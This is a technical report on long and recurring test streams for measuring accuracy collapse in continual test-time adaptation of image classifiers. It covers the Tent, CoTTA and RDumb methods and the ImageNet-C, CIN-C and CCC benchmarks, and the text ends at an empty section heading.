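# Long and recurring test streams for measuring collapse in continual test-time adaptation

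## What a test stream measures in test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation (TTA) is a group of machine-learning methods that update a trained model during use, from unlabelled test inputs only. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier trained on clean photographs loses accuracy on blurred, noisy or snowy ones, and whoever runs it usually has no labels for the new images and often no access to the training data. TTA tries to recover some of the lost accuracy using just the model and the incoming images.

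In continual TTA, the kind of image keeps changing during the test. Each update stays in the model's weights and affects later predictions unless the method itself resets the model. Over a long run, these updates can ruin the classifier, and a short test can miss this. The baseline is the source model (the trained model before any adaptation), run unchanged on the same images.

### The adaptation loop

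A test stream is an ordered sequence of unlabelled batches. For each image in a batch, the model predicts a probability for every class. A loss is computed from those probabilities without labels, and the optimiser takes one gradient step on some of the weights. The updated model then processes the next batch. Each update is called an adaptation step, so 1,000 steps at a batch size of 64 use 64,000 images. A domain is a stretch of the stream with one kind of data, such as images with one type of blur.

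The test images have labels, but these are used only for scoring. Each batch is scored once, using the model's weights when the batch arrived. If a(t) is the accuracy on batch t, the main result reported for a stream of T batches is usually the mean of a(1) to a(T). This mean averages over T versions of the model rather than describing any single one, so high accuracy early in the stream can hide low accuracy at the end.

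Papers differ on whether the model adapts to a batch before or after predicting on it. In *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), the method on which much later work builds, the model predicts first, so a weight update affects only the next batch. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) has the model adapt to a batch before making its final prediction on it.

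### Entropy minimisation

The mildest form of adaptation involves no training. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean μ from each feature, divide by a standard deviation σ, and apply a learned scale γ and shift β. Normally μ and σ come from the training images, and they are wrong for corrupted images. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) replaced them with values measured on the test images. This raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, from 39.2% to 50.7% on corrupted ImageNet photographs.

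Tent does the same and also trains γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. Its loss is the entropy of the predictions,

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the probability the model gives to class c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes share it equally. Wang and colleagues chose it because low-entropy predictions had lower error rates on corrupted images, so confidence can stand in, roughly, for a label. On the same corrupted photographs Tent reached 44.0% error, against 49.9% for new normalisation statistics alone.

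Take an image with three possible classes, cat, dog and fox, and suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 (invented figures, like the step size below). The entropy is 0.60 × 0.51 + 0.30 × 1.20 + 0.10 × 2.30 ≈ 0.90, where the maximum for three classes is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The gradient of the entropy with respect to the raw score of class c is −p(c)[ln p(c) + H], which comes to −0.23 for cat, +0.09 for dog and +0.14 for fox. Descent moves against the gradient, so the cat score goes up and the other two go down. A step of size 1 on the scores themselves gives new probabilities of 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08, and the entropy falls to 0.81. (Tent reaches the scores only indirectly, through γ and β.)

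If the picture shows a cat, the update has helped. If it shows a dog, the update has lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.24. The loss improves by the same amount either way, because its calculation doesn't use the true label. All images share the same γ and β, so an update that moves one misclassified dog towards "cat" tends to do the same to similar dogs in the next batch, which then produce further updates in the same direction.

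Test samples differ in how much they help or harm adaptation. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) adapted a ResNet-50 on subsets of a noisy image set, chosen by prediction entropy. Low-entropy images contributed most to the gain, and images with very high entropy could make the adapted model worse. They conclude that a method should skip uncertain images, which is sensible, though it would still adapt on images that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

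A model can also minimise entropy without classifying well. A single prediction reaches zero entropy if the model assigns all probability to its top class, and Wang and colleagues guard against this by optimising shared parameters over a whole batch. This is only a partial safeguard, because a model that answers "cat" with certainty to every image also has zero entropy on the batch. Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, found that Tent degrades towards such a trivial solution on corrupted ImageNet images as the sequence grows longer. They report a drift towards some classes even when the stream contains all classes in equal numbers and random order.

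### Pseudo-labels and the mean teacher

A pseudo-label is a class, or a set of class probabilities, that a model assigns to an unlabelled image and that training then treats as the true answer. Entropy minimisation is the case in which the model's current prediction serves as its own pseudo-label, as Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, point out. Their own method, CoTTA, takes its pseudo-labels from a mean teacher instead. This is a second copy of the network whose weights θ′ follow those of the trained copy, the student, as a running average:

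θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ,

with α slightly below 1. Döbler, Marsden and Yang (2022), in *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation*, use the same device, on the ground that the averaged model predicts more accurately than the latest student. At α = 0.999, a student's weights keep half their initial share in the teacher for about 690 steps (arithmetic). Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions. If they all point the same way, the teacher drifts along with the student, only later.

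CoTTA has a second safeguard for that reason. After each step, it resets a small random share of the student's weights to the source model's values. Wang and colleagues set this share at 1% in their experiments on small images, while *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes CoTTA with 0.1%. These rates imply that a weight would go an average of 100 steps between resets at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. The difference matters because the method is meant to stay near the source.

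### ImageNet-C and the order of labels

Most of the long streams in this field derive from ImageNet-C or its smaller relatives. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 object classes, and applied fifteen computer-generated corruptions:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse;
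- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each comes in five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies and 3.75 million images (arithmetic). CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to small images in 10 and 100 classes, with 10,000 images per corruption at each severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the set to test fixed networks and asked people not to train on the corrupted images. TTA trains on them, but without the labels.

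According to Press and colleagues, early TTA studies restarted from the source model for each of the 75 copies, so damage from one corruption never carried over to the next. Each run works out to 782 steps at a batch size of 64. Continual tests join copies end to end, and the best-known such stream has 750,000 images.

The order of the classes matters, as does the order of the corruptions. When the order is independent, each batch is a random draw from all classes, but when labels are correlated, images of the same class arrive close together and a batch holds few classes. In *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, Yuan, Xie and Li (2023) give the examples of a car on a motorway, which mostly encounters vehicles, and a surveillance camera, which records far more people after working hours than during them. They simulate this correlation by sampling from a Dirichlet distribution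 with a default concentration parameter of 0.1. Smaller values bunch the classes more tightly.

Correlated labels distort the normalisation statistics. The mean and spread of a batch reflect both the corruption and the objects in it, and the normalisation layer cannot separate the two. A batch of only ships contains a lot of blue, which the layer removes as it would a colour cast. Yuan and colleagues saw the performance of batch-norm adaptation fall rapidly as the correlation increased. *Towards Real-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) uses correlated streams in which some classes are also rarer than others over the whole run.

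### Two definitions of collapse

Press and colleagues call a model collapsed when its classification accuracy falls below that of the source model, and this report uses "collapse" in that sense unless noted otherwise. The criterion is practical because an operator whose model has collapsed would have done better not to adapt it.

Hoang and colleagues say that a model has collapsed from some step onward if the probability that it predicts any of a certain set of classes goes to zero, even though those classes still occur in the data. This is called "prediction collapse" here. They hold that the model cannot recover from this state without a full reset, and they derive conditions for it in a toy two-class model. Other authors use "collapse" for something more extreme. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) use it for a model that assigns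 all inputs to a few classes.

The two definitions can come apart in both directions. Suppose a stream holds ten classes in equal numbers and the source model is right 50% of the time. One adapted model still predicts every class about a tenth of the time but mixes them up, and its accuracy is 40%. It has collapsed, with no prediction collapse. Another adapted model has stopped predicting "truck" altogether and gets 80% of the other nine classes right. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 80% = 72%, far above the source model, and yet it meets the definition of prediction collapse. (All figures invented.)

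Late in a bad run, the definitions of collapse tend to agree, because a model that predicts only a few classes also has low accuracy. If a test stream has C equally common classes and the model predicts only k of them, its accuracy is at most k/C. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a model that predicts only five can reach at most 0.5%, which is worse than practically any source model.

Measuring accuracy requires labels, which are available in the laboratory but mostly not in use. The spread of predictions can be measured without labels, and Lim and colleagues use it to trigger resets. But without labels, it is impossible to tell whether the model has stopped predicting a class or the class has stopped appearing in the data, which happens often when labels are correlated.

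### Failure at once and slow decline

Some adaptation fails from the first batch. Schneider and colleagues found that a model using normalisation statistics from the test batch alone needs about eight images per batch to beat the source model, because estimates from smaller batches are too noisy. This failure doesn't depend on weight changes or accumulated error, so a few batches reveal it as well as a million images would.

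Slow decline looks quite different. In a clear case from the CoTTA paper, Wang and colleagues ran several methods on the fifteen corruptions of CIFAR-100-C in sequence, at the highest severity and without resets. The table shows the classification error in per cent for selected corruptions.

| Corruption (place in the stream) | Source model | Batch-norm adaptation | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (1) | 73.0 | 42.1 | 37.2 |
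| Impulse noise (3) | 39.4 | 42.7 | 41.7 |
| Defocus blur (4) | 29.3 | 27.6 | 37.9 |
| Snow (8) | 39.5 | 34.9 | 58.4 |
| JPEG compression (15) | 41.2 | 41.2 | 90.4 |
| Mean of all fifteen | 46.4 | 35.4 | 60.9 |

Batch-norm adaptation is a useful control because it recomputes its statistics for every batch and carries nothing forward. The gap between it and Tent therefore reflects the weights Tent trains rather than the difficulty of the images. Tent is ahead by 4.9 points on the first corruption, loses its lead at the fourth, and is behind by 49.2 points on the last (our calculation).

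When Tent collapsed depends on the window over which accuracy is measured, and the definition does not specify one. When each corruption is scored separately, Tent first does worse than the source model on the third, impulse noise. But so does batch-norm adaptation, which cannot accumulate damage, so this result is better explained by impulse noise than by decline. On the running mean, Tent is still slightly ahead after eight corruptions and 80,000 images, at 44.9% error against 45.4%, and falls behind only at the ninth (arithmetic). A study that stopped at the eighth could have reported a small success, even though Tent had already done worse than the source model on three corruptions in a row.

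Safeguards can slow the decline so that it happens over a much longer run. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) ran a version of CoTTA with a coefficient of 0.9999 in its teacher update through CIFAR-10-C 100 times, and that version's accuracy eventually dropped below the comparison technique's. A single pass would not have shown this, though falling behind another technique is not itself collapse.

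### The methods in brief

The following methods recur in studies of long streams. Most combine a few of the parts above: new normalisation statistics, a filter on samples, a teacher, and a way to pull the adapted model back towards the source model.

| Method | What it does | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-norm adaptation | Normalises with the statistics of the test images; trains no weights | Schneider and colleagues, 2020 |
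| Tent | Also trains the normalisation scales and shifts to lower entropy | Wang and colleagues, 2020 |
| ETA | Minimises entropy, but skips uncertain images and those whose predictions resemble the recent average | Niu and colleagues, 2022 |
| EATA | ETA plus a penalty that holds important weights near their source values | Niu and colleagues, 2022 |
| CoTTA | Trains all weights on a mean teacher's pseudo-labels, which it averages over altered copies of difficult images; resets a few random weights at each step | Wang and colleagues, 2022 |
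| RDumb | Runs ETA's loss and resets the whole model every 1,000 steps | Press and colleagues, 2023 |
| RoTTA | Trains a student on a class-balanced memory of recent, confident images, with a mean teacher and slowly moving normalisation statistics | Yuan and colleagues, 2023 |
| RMT | Uses a mean teacher with a loss that tolerates wrong labels better, and pulls features towards the source model's class averages | Döbler and colleagues, 2022 |
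| ROID | Favours certain and varied predictions, blends the weights with the source model's at each step, and corrects for shifts in class frequency | Marsden and colleagues, 2023 |
| TRIBE | Combines self-training across three networks with a balanced form of normalisation, for streams with uneven classes | *Towards Real-World Test-Time Adaptation*, 2023 |
| PeTTA | Measures how far the features have moved from the source model's, and adapts more cautiously as the distance grows | Hoang and colleagues, 2023 |
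| ASR | Resets when predictions become too concentrated, starting with the layers nearest the output | Lim and colleagues, 2026 |

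## One pass through fifteen corruptions: Concatenated ImageNet-C

### The older test and its restarts

Early TTA papers restored the source model before each corruption of ImageNet-C, which erased any accumulated damage. The EATA paper (Niu et al., 2022) still used this test for its main results. At the highest severity, Tent had a lower error than the source model on all fifteen corruptions, with a mean of 57.4% against 82.0% (arithmetic).

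The restarts in effect reset the model every 782 steps, more often than RDumb, which resets every 1,000. The runs are also short enough to make a method look better than it is. Press and colleagues found that ETA reaches its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declines more slowly than it rose, so most of a 782-step run falls close to the peak.

A restart also requires telling the method that the corruption has changed, and in the CoTTA paper Wang and colleagues object that this information is usually unavailable in practice. They ran Tent with and without restarts on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. The table shows the classification error in per cent for selected corruptions.

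| Corruption (place in the stream) | Tent, restored before each corruption | Tent, never restored |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (1) | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Shot noise (2) | 23.5 | 20.6 |
| Impulse noise (3) | 33.0 | 28.6 |
| Defocus blur (4) | 12.0 | 14.4 |
| Contrast (12) | 12.1 | 20.3 |
| JPEG compression (15) | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| Mean of all fifteen | 18.6 | 20.7 |

Carrying the weights forward helps at first. The second and third corruptions are also types of noise, and what Tent learned on Gaussian noise lowers its error on both. From defocus blur onwards, the inherited weights mostly raise its error, by 8.2 points on contrast. The older test measures neither effect because it doesn't carry weights from one corruption to the next.

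### Joining the corruptions end to end

Concatenated ImageNet-C (CIN-C) presents the fifteen corruptions at severity 5 one after another, without restarts, with 50,000 images each. The model gets no signal when the corruption changes. Press and colleagues named the stream and credit its design to the CoTTA paper.

In that paper, Wang and colleagues ran the ImageNet-C sequence in ten different orders. The mean error was 82.4% for the source model, 72.1% for batch-norm adaptation, 66.5% for Tent and 63.0% for CoTTA. So Tent did not collapse in the ImageNet test that introduced the continual protocol, and it beat the source model by almost 16 points. The paper's evidence that Tent declines comes from its other tests. Tent's performance fell steeply on CIFAR-100-C, as described earlier, and more mildly on CIFAR-10-C, where it did worse than batch-norm adaptation on ten of the last twelve corruptions.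 Its scores also fell over ten rounds of a task in which the model labels every pixel of driving scenes.

Wang and colleagues concluded that CoTTA avoids this long-term deterioration, and they credited its random resetting of weights. On CIFAR-10-C, adding the resets to the rest of the method lowered the mean error from 17.4% to 16.2%. The gain was 0.2 points on the first corruption and 3.0 points on contrast, the twelfth, as one would expect if the resets limit accumulated error. This is decent evidence for the mechanism but weak evidence about the long term, since the whole CIFAR-10-C stream has only 150,000 images.

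Niu and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from ImageNet-C. After each corruption, they also tested the adapted model on the clean validation photographs to see how much of its original ability it had kept. Tent's accuracy on both corrupted and clean images fell rapidly after the first three corruptions, eventually reaching 0%. EATA's clean accuracy stayed close to the source model's. Its mean error on the corrupted images was 52.0% without restarts and 52.2% with them (arithmetic), so running for nearly 12,000 steps without a restart did not measurably increase EATA's error.

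Press and colleagues later ran both methods, and several others, through ten orders of CIN-C. Tent's mean accuracy was 15.6%, against 18.0% for the source model. That counts as collapse, but by a small margin. The reported spread for Tent is 3.5 points, so it may well have beaten the source model in some orders. The mean also understates how bad the model is by the end, because it includes the early corruptions, on which Tent does well.

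### A stream a tenth as long

These three results for Tent on what looks like the same test are hard to reconcile, and one likely reason is that the streams differ in length. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives 5,000 images per corruption as the usual figure for ImageNet-C in the protocol that CoTTA introduced, and lists many later papers that follow that protocol. CIN-C has 50,000. The shorter version has become so familiar that Lim and colleagues describe CIN-C's figure as ten times more than the original, although Hendrycks and Dietterich's original set also has 50,000 images per corruption.

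The step counts and resets below are arithmetic, for a batch size of 64.

| Test | Images per corruption | Images in all | Adaptation steps | Resets at one per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One corruption, then a restart | 50,000 | 50,000 | 782 | 0 |
| Short ImageNet-C stream | 5,000 | 75,000 | about 1,170 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10-C or CIFAR-100-C stream | 10,000 | 150,000 | about 2,340 | 2 |
| CIN-C | 50,000 | 750,000 | about 11,700 | 11 |

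The short stream covers fifteen corruptions but is only 1.5 times as long as the older test on a single corruption. It tests adaptation to quick changes, with a new corruption about every 78 steps, and leaves little time for accumulated damage to appear.

It is also too short to test most of the safeguards. RDumb resets once, after 64,000 images, in the middle of the thirteenth corruption. Up to that point it is simply ETA, so the two methods have identical scores on 85% of the stream. The slower safeguards in CoTTA barely come into play either. If each step resets 0.1% of the weights, about 31% of them have never been reset when the short stream ends. A mean teacher with α = 0.999 still consists of 31% source weights at that point, which would make almost any method look stable. By the end of CIN-C both figures are practically zero. (All arithmetic.)

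Wang and colleagues do not state in the main paper how many ImageNet-C images they used. If the survey's figure applies to their runs, Tent had only about 1,170 steps in which to collapse, so its good score is not surprising. But stream length cannot be the whole explanation, because the error of batch-norm adaptation also differs, at 72.1% in the CoTTA paper and 68.5% in the runs by Press and colleagues. This method carries nothing from one batch to the next, so a longer stream should not change its score. The two set-ups must also differ in some other way, perhaps in batch size.

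A long test stream does not always cause collapse. Press and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severity 5 until Tent had seen 100 million images, and Tent still performed better than the source model. They take this as a reason to run long tests on ImageNet rather than on small images with ten classes.

### Where CIN-C falls short

Press and colleagues' most serious complaint about CIN-C is that it ends too early. CoTTA's accuracy fell during the stream, with a mean of 34.0%, but was still above the source model's at the end, so it is unclear whether it would have levelled off or kept falling. ETA's accuracy did not decline. Both methods later fell below the source model on the CCC stream, which is ten times longer.

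A slow decline can easily go unnoticed in a stream of this length. Suppose, using invented figures, that a method starts 25 points above the source model and loses 1.5 points every 1,000 steps. On the short ImageNet-C stream it loses less than 2 points, which could be mistaken for noise. On CIN-C it loses about 18 points and still finishes above the source model. It would fall below the source model only after some 16,700 steps, or 1.07 million images.

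A test stream that ends early can also make a safeguard look harmful. EATA, which adds a weight penalty to ETA, scored 41.8% accuracy on CIN-C against ETA's 43.8%, so someone choosing between them on this evidence would drop the penalty.

Another problem is that difficulty jumps from one corruption to the next. In the results of Niu and colleagues, the source model's accuracy at severity 5 ranges from 1.8% on impulse noise to 58.9% on brightness. Fog, brightness and contrast come one after another in the usual order, and the source model scores 24.4%, 58.9% and 5.4% on them. Its accuracy rises by 34.5 points and then drops by 53.5, even though its weights don't change. An adapted model's accuracy will swing in much the same way, which makes a gradual loss of a few points hard to see.

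Subtracting the source model's accuracy, or that of batch-norm adaptation, removes some of this. Difficulty still affects the adaptation itself, because a model given the noise corruptions first makes its early updates from predictions that are mostly wrong. Shuffling the order and averaging helps with that, but the results then vary widely between runs. In the tests by Press and colleagues, the variation was largest for SLR, a method with an entropy-like loss and an extra term that favors predicting the classes equally often. SLR averaged 12.4% on CIN-C with a spread of 7.7 points, so its mean is a poor predictor of any single run.

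The last complaint is that every change in CIN-C is abrupt. The stream switches fourteen times from one corruption at full strength to another. Press and colleagues point out that many real changes are gradual, such as nightfall or dust building up on a lens, and that a stable method should cope with those as well.

An experiment in the CoTTA paper suggests that smooth changes may not be easier on the model than abrupt ones. Wang and colleagues built a gradual version of CIFAR-10-C in which each corruption rises from severity 1 to 5 and returns to 1 before the next begins. Averaged over ten corruption orders, Tent's error was 30.7%, against 24.8% for the source model and 13.7% for batch-norm adaptation. Tent collapsed here but not on the abrupt version, where its error was 20.7%, against 43.5% for the source model. The difference may have little to do with smoothness. Each corruption now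 passes through nine stages, so the stream is nine times as long if every stage uses all 10,000 images. The source model also makes fewer errors at the lower severities, which leaves Tent less room to improve on it.

Of these complaints, the stream's early end matters most to readers of published scores, because it can reverse a conclusion. Uneven difficulty makes the results noisier, and abrupt changes limit the situations they apply to. A stream of 750,000 images is still a fair test for someone who plans to restart the model before it has processed that many.

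### Single-pass tests in 2026

One pass through the corruptions is still the norm. Maharana and colleagues call the CoTTA protocol "the standard and most widely adopted evaluation setting" in continual TTA. In their account of that protocol, the corruptions arrive in a fixed order at severity 5, the model is never told where one ends, and the result is the mean error over all fifteen. (The survey also uses "single pass" in another sense, for the rule that a model sees each batch only once. A stream that repeats its corruptions a hundred times can obey that rule.)

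Many papers extend the protocol by repeating the sequence, often for ten rounds. The idea goes back to the CoTTA paper, which ran a model through four driving conditions ten times. According to the survey, smooth transitions, irregular durations and correlated labels have since become separate settings. The single pass is still used alongside them.

Maharana and colleagues acknowledge that the standard protocol is limited to fifteen known corruptions at a uniform worst-case strength, and they argue that its fixed order lets methods benefit from predictability. They advise against reading the scores as a general measure of continual adaptation. They do not list length among the protocol's limits, though Press and colleagues put it first.

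Lim and colleagues state that the standard benchmarks are unsuitable for judging stability over long runs, and they test their method, ASR, on CCC and on streams that repeat a few difficult domains twenty times. They also include CIN-C, which earlier papers used to show stability in comparison with Tent.

Papers on most other new methods first present a mean error over one pass, which can hide the decline that the continual protocol was meant to expose. In the survey's comparison on CIFAR-10-C, Tent has a mean error of 20.7% and the source model 43.5%, which makes Tent look mediocre but functional. The mean doesn't show that Tent's error on contrast rises from 12.1% with a restart to 20.3% without one.

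## How the Continually Changing Corruptions stream is generated

To replace CIN-C, Press and colleagues wanted a longer stream that changes gradually and stays equally difficult throughout. Existing data could not provide this. The longest TTA datasets had hundreds of thousands of labelled images, and several collections of real video consisted of 10- to 20-second clips. Press and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates the stream, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC; "Continuously" in the original name). One run has 7.5 million images.

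The program takes photographs from the ImageNet validation set and applies two corruptions to each. Over tens of thousands of images, one corruption fades out while the other fades in. The program sets each corruption's strength using a table of measured accuracies, so that the mixture stays about equally hard for the source model.

### Two corruptions on every image

Press and colleagues interpolated the settings behind ImageNet-C's five severities to get 21 levels, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. If a blur had a radius of 4 pixels at severity 2 and 6 pixels at severity 3 (invented figures), linear interpolation would give 4.5 pixels at severity 2.25.

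The program then corrupts each image using a first corruption c₁ with severity s₁ and a second corruption c₂ with severity s₂. It applies c₁ to the image and c₂ to the result. The order matters because a blur smooths noise already in the image but not noise added afterwards. A corruption at severity 0 leaves the image unchanged, so each transition can begin with c₁ alone and end with c₂ alone.

### Calibration on 5,000 photographs

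The program needs a measure of how hard each combination is. Press and colleagues corrupted the same 5,000 validation photographs with each combination separately and recorded the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich had measured difficulty with AlexNet, a 2012 network that Press and colleagues considered less relevant by the time of their own work.

The reported size of this calibration, more than 463 million images, matches a direct calculation. Fifteen corruptions make 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs, and 21 severity levels for each member of a pair make 21 × 21 = 441 combinations. With 5,000 images for each combination in each pair, the total is 210 × 441 × 5,000 = 463,050,000.

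Press and colleagues must have calibrated noise-then-blur separately from blur-then-noise, because ignoring the order of the corruptions would halve the total to about 232 million images. The total also supports the severity steps of 0.25 given in the main text. The description of the calibration table in their appendix implies steps of 0.2, but those would require about 710 million images.

Calibration took most of the project's computing time and covers more than twice as many images as all the finished runs together (arithmetic). It only has to be done once, because the same tables work for every difficulty level and every order of corruptions, and they would also work for a longer stream.

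### The search for a path

For each pair of corruptions, the calibration results form a grid, with s₁ along one side and s₂ along the other. A transition is a path through this grid that starts with the first corruption alone, at (s₁, 0), and ends when s₁ reaches zero. Each move either lowers s₁ by 0.25 or raises s₂ by 0.25. Here is a much coarser grid with three severities and invented accuracies in per cent.

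| | Blur 0 | Blur 1 | Blur 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 2 | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| Noise 1 | 38 | 22 | 12 |
| Noise 0 | 76 | 40 | 20 |

Suppose the target accuracy is 20%. Removing all the noise before adding any blur would take the model through clean images, where its accuracy is 76%. Adding all the blur first would lower accuracy to 5%. Alternating between adding blur and removing noise, starting with blur, gives accuracies of 20, 12, 22, 12 and 20%, all within 8 points of the target.

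Press and colleagues give two descriptions of how the path is chosen. In the main text, each move keeps the accuracy as close to the target as possible. In the appendix, the search returns the path whose average accuracy is closest to the target. These rules can select different paths. In the example, the alternating path averages 17.2%. A path that lowers the noise first has accuracies of 20, 38, 22, 12 and 20%, which average 22.4%, so the appendix's rule would select it over the alternating path despite the jump to 38%.

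On the full grid this could matter more, because about 138 billion paths start at severity 5 (arithmetic) and a great many of them must have averages close to any reachable target. The averaging rule does not favour the steady paths, so it cannot guarantee by itself that the stream behaves as the main text describes. The stream probably does behave that way, since Press and colleagues plot the ResNet-50's accuracy alongside the two severities to show that accuracy stays stable during transitions.

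The appendix's version also chooses the starting severity separately for each pair. If a transition ends with snow at severity 4, the next one might start with snow at 3.75. Accuracy should be similar at both severities, so any jump is probably small, but the stream may not be perfectly smooth where two transitions meet.

### Difficulty, speed and order

Press and colleagues report baseline accuracies of 34%, 17% and 2% for the three difficulty levels, CCC-Easy, CCC-Medium and CCC-Hard. In the instructions published with their code, the target accuracies for generating these levels are instead 40%, 20% and 0%. The figures in the paper thus seem to be what the source model achieved on the finished streams. The program randomly crops the photographs, which may explain part of the gap on Easy and Medium because cropping can remove part of the object.

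The transition speed is the number of images at each point of a path, either 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000, so a larger number means a slower change. Dividing by a batch size of 64 gives about 16 to 78 adaptation steps before each slight change in the corruption.

One of three random seeds sets the order of the corruptions. Three levels, three speeds and three orders give 27 runs, which add up to 202.5 million images. The usual score for a level is the mean over its nine runs.

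In the table below, the numbers of transitions are arithmetic from the mean path lengths.

| Level | Target in the code | Accuracy of the source ResNet-50 | Points per transition: mean (range) | Transitions per run at 1,000 / 2,000 / 5,000 images per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 34.1% | 22.8 (11–36) | 329 / 164 / 66 |
| Medium | 20% | 17.3% | 33.9 (21–41) | 221 / 111 / 44 |
| Hard | 0% | 1.5% | 41 (no variation) | 183 / 91 / 37 |

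A path's length depends only on the severity at which the first corruption starts and the severity at which the second ends, because the path has one point for its start and one for every move of 0.25. Calculating from the mean lengths gives an average severity for a corruption on its own of about 2.7 on Easy and 4.1 on Medium. On Hard it is always 5, because the paths have 41 points, which is possible only when both corruptions reach full strength.

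A target accuracy of 0% also determines the path on Hard. If more corruption always lowers accuracy, the hardest path raises the second corruption to full strength before reducing the first. At least one corruption is then at severity 5 throughout the run, and both are at severity 5 halfway through each transition.

Every transition on Hard also takes the same number of images, so the changes come at regular intervals. Lim and colleagues object that real changes rarely follow a fixed schedule, so they made a variant of CCC in which each corruption lasts 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches, chosen at random. With 64 images per batch, that averages about 171,000 images per corruption. Averaged over its three speeds, a transition in the original takes about 61,000 images on Easy and 109,000 on Hard (our calculation). The variant therefore changes more slowly as well as less regularly, which complicates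 comparing the two.

### One run in numbers

For example, a Medium run with 2,000 images per point might have reached zoom blur, with snow as the next corruption. The program draws 2,000 photographs at random, randomly crops and flips each one, and applies zoom blur alone, perhaps at severity 4. For the next 2,000 photographs, it either reduces the blur to 3.75 or adds snow at 0.25, depending on the path. It continues this way until only snow remains, then draws a new corruption and gradually replaces snow with it.

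An average transition of 33.9 points takes about 68,000 images, or 1,060 adaptation steps. The run therefore fits about 111 transitions, and each of the fifteen corruptions appears about seven times (all calculated figures). In CIN-C, each appears once. Press and colleagues say that Medium at this speed roughly matches CIN-C in difficulty and pace. The source model's scores, 17.3% on Medium and 18.0% on CIN-C, support this.

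CCC is therefore both long and recurring, though it has no fixed cycle. According to the pseudocode, the program picks each new corruption at random from the others. The abstract of *CCC*, an earlier version presented at a 2022 workshop, also describes "random walks through different corruption types". Snow, for example, can return after a single transition away from it or stay absent for dozens. A corruption would appear seven times on average in such a run, and most would appear between about five and ten times (arithmetic). A run that stopped after one million images would have about 15 transitions, so a typical corruption would appear just once.

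### Which corruptions each level contains

The count of seven is based on using all fifteen corruptions. *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation* (2024) gives fifteen for every level, and the pseudocode also draws from fifteen. Lim and colleagues instead list four on Easy (Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise and contrast), thirteen on Medium and fourteen on Hard.

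Some restriction on which corruptions are used seems necessary. Every transition starts and ends with a single corruption, so the difficulty can hold steady only if that corruption can reach the target accuracy by itself. Brightness can't, because the source model still scored 58.9% on full-strength brightness in tests by Niu and colleagues, well above all three targets. Consistent with this, Lim and colleagues leave brightness out of all three lists.

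But by the same reasoning, Lim and colleagues seem to have swapped the lists for Easy and Hard. Almost any corruption can bring the source model's accuracy down to 40%, but only a few can bring it close to zero, so Easy should have the most types. When Lim and colleagues needed corruptions on which the source model scores below 10% for another test, they chose contrast and three types of noise, the same four that they list under Easy. Their list for Hard includes fog, on which the source model scored 24.4% in Niu and colleagues' tests. A single point of pure fog would add about 0.6 percentage points (24.4/41) to the average accuracy on a 41-point path, and the average accuracy on Hard is only 1.5%.

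If the labels are swapped, each corruption comes back much more often on Hard than the average of seven suggests. A Hard run at 2,000 images per point has about 91 transitions, so each of four types would appear about 23 times, compared with six or seven times for each of fourteen types. Lim and colleagues name repetition as one of the features of CCC that contribute to collapse, so the number of types could affect how to interpret the scores on Hard. On Medium, using thirteen or fifteen types makes little difference, since each returns seven to nine times in either case.

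### Are images reused?

A run draws on only the 50,000 validation photographs, which works out to about 150 uses of each, compared with fifteen in CIN-C. Random crops, flips and changing corruptions make an exact duplicate very unlikely. Press and colleagues say that their process can generate very long datasets "without reusing images", which is true only of the finished images.

A given photograph returns after 50,000 images on average, or about 780 adaptation steps. On Medium at 2,000 images per point, this works out to less than one average transition, so the same photograph will often appear twice during a single change, such as from zoom blur to snow, with a different crop and slightly different severities.

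When a photograph reappears in the stream, an adapting model has already updated its weights on it, so the model's later predictions are not on entirely new data. The earlier update may help if the model's first prediction was right, but may reinforce the error if it was wrong.

Press and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which TTA methods performed better after more than one pass over ImageNet-C. They give these as a reason to test several transition speeds, but the studies also suggest that repeated photographs can help some methods. Press and colleagues did not compare CCC with a stream of photographs that never repeat, so it is unknown how much the repetition helps or harms methods on CCC. Such a stream would be difficult to build from ImageNet because the source model has already been trained on the well over a million labelled photographs in the training set.

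Despite this reuse, CCC can still test whether a model collapses over many updates, but a long CCC stream is less varied than a long deployment would be. A camera used for months would record new objects and backgrounds as well as new weather, whereas CCC varies only the crop and the corruption.

### Constant difficulty, but for which model?

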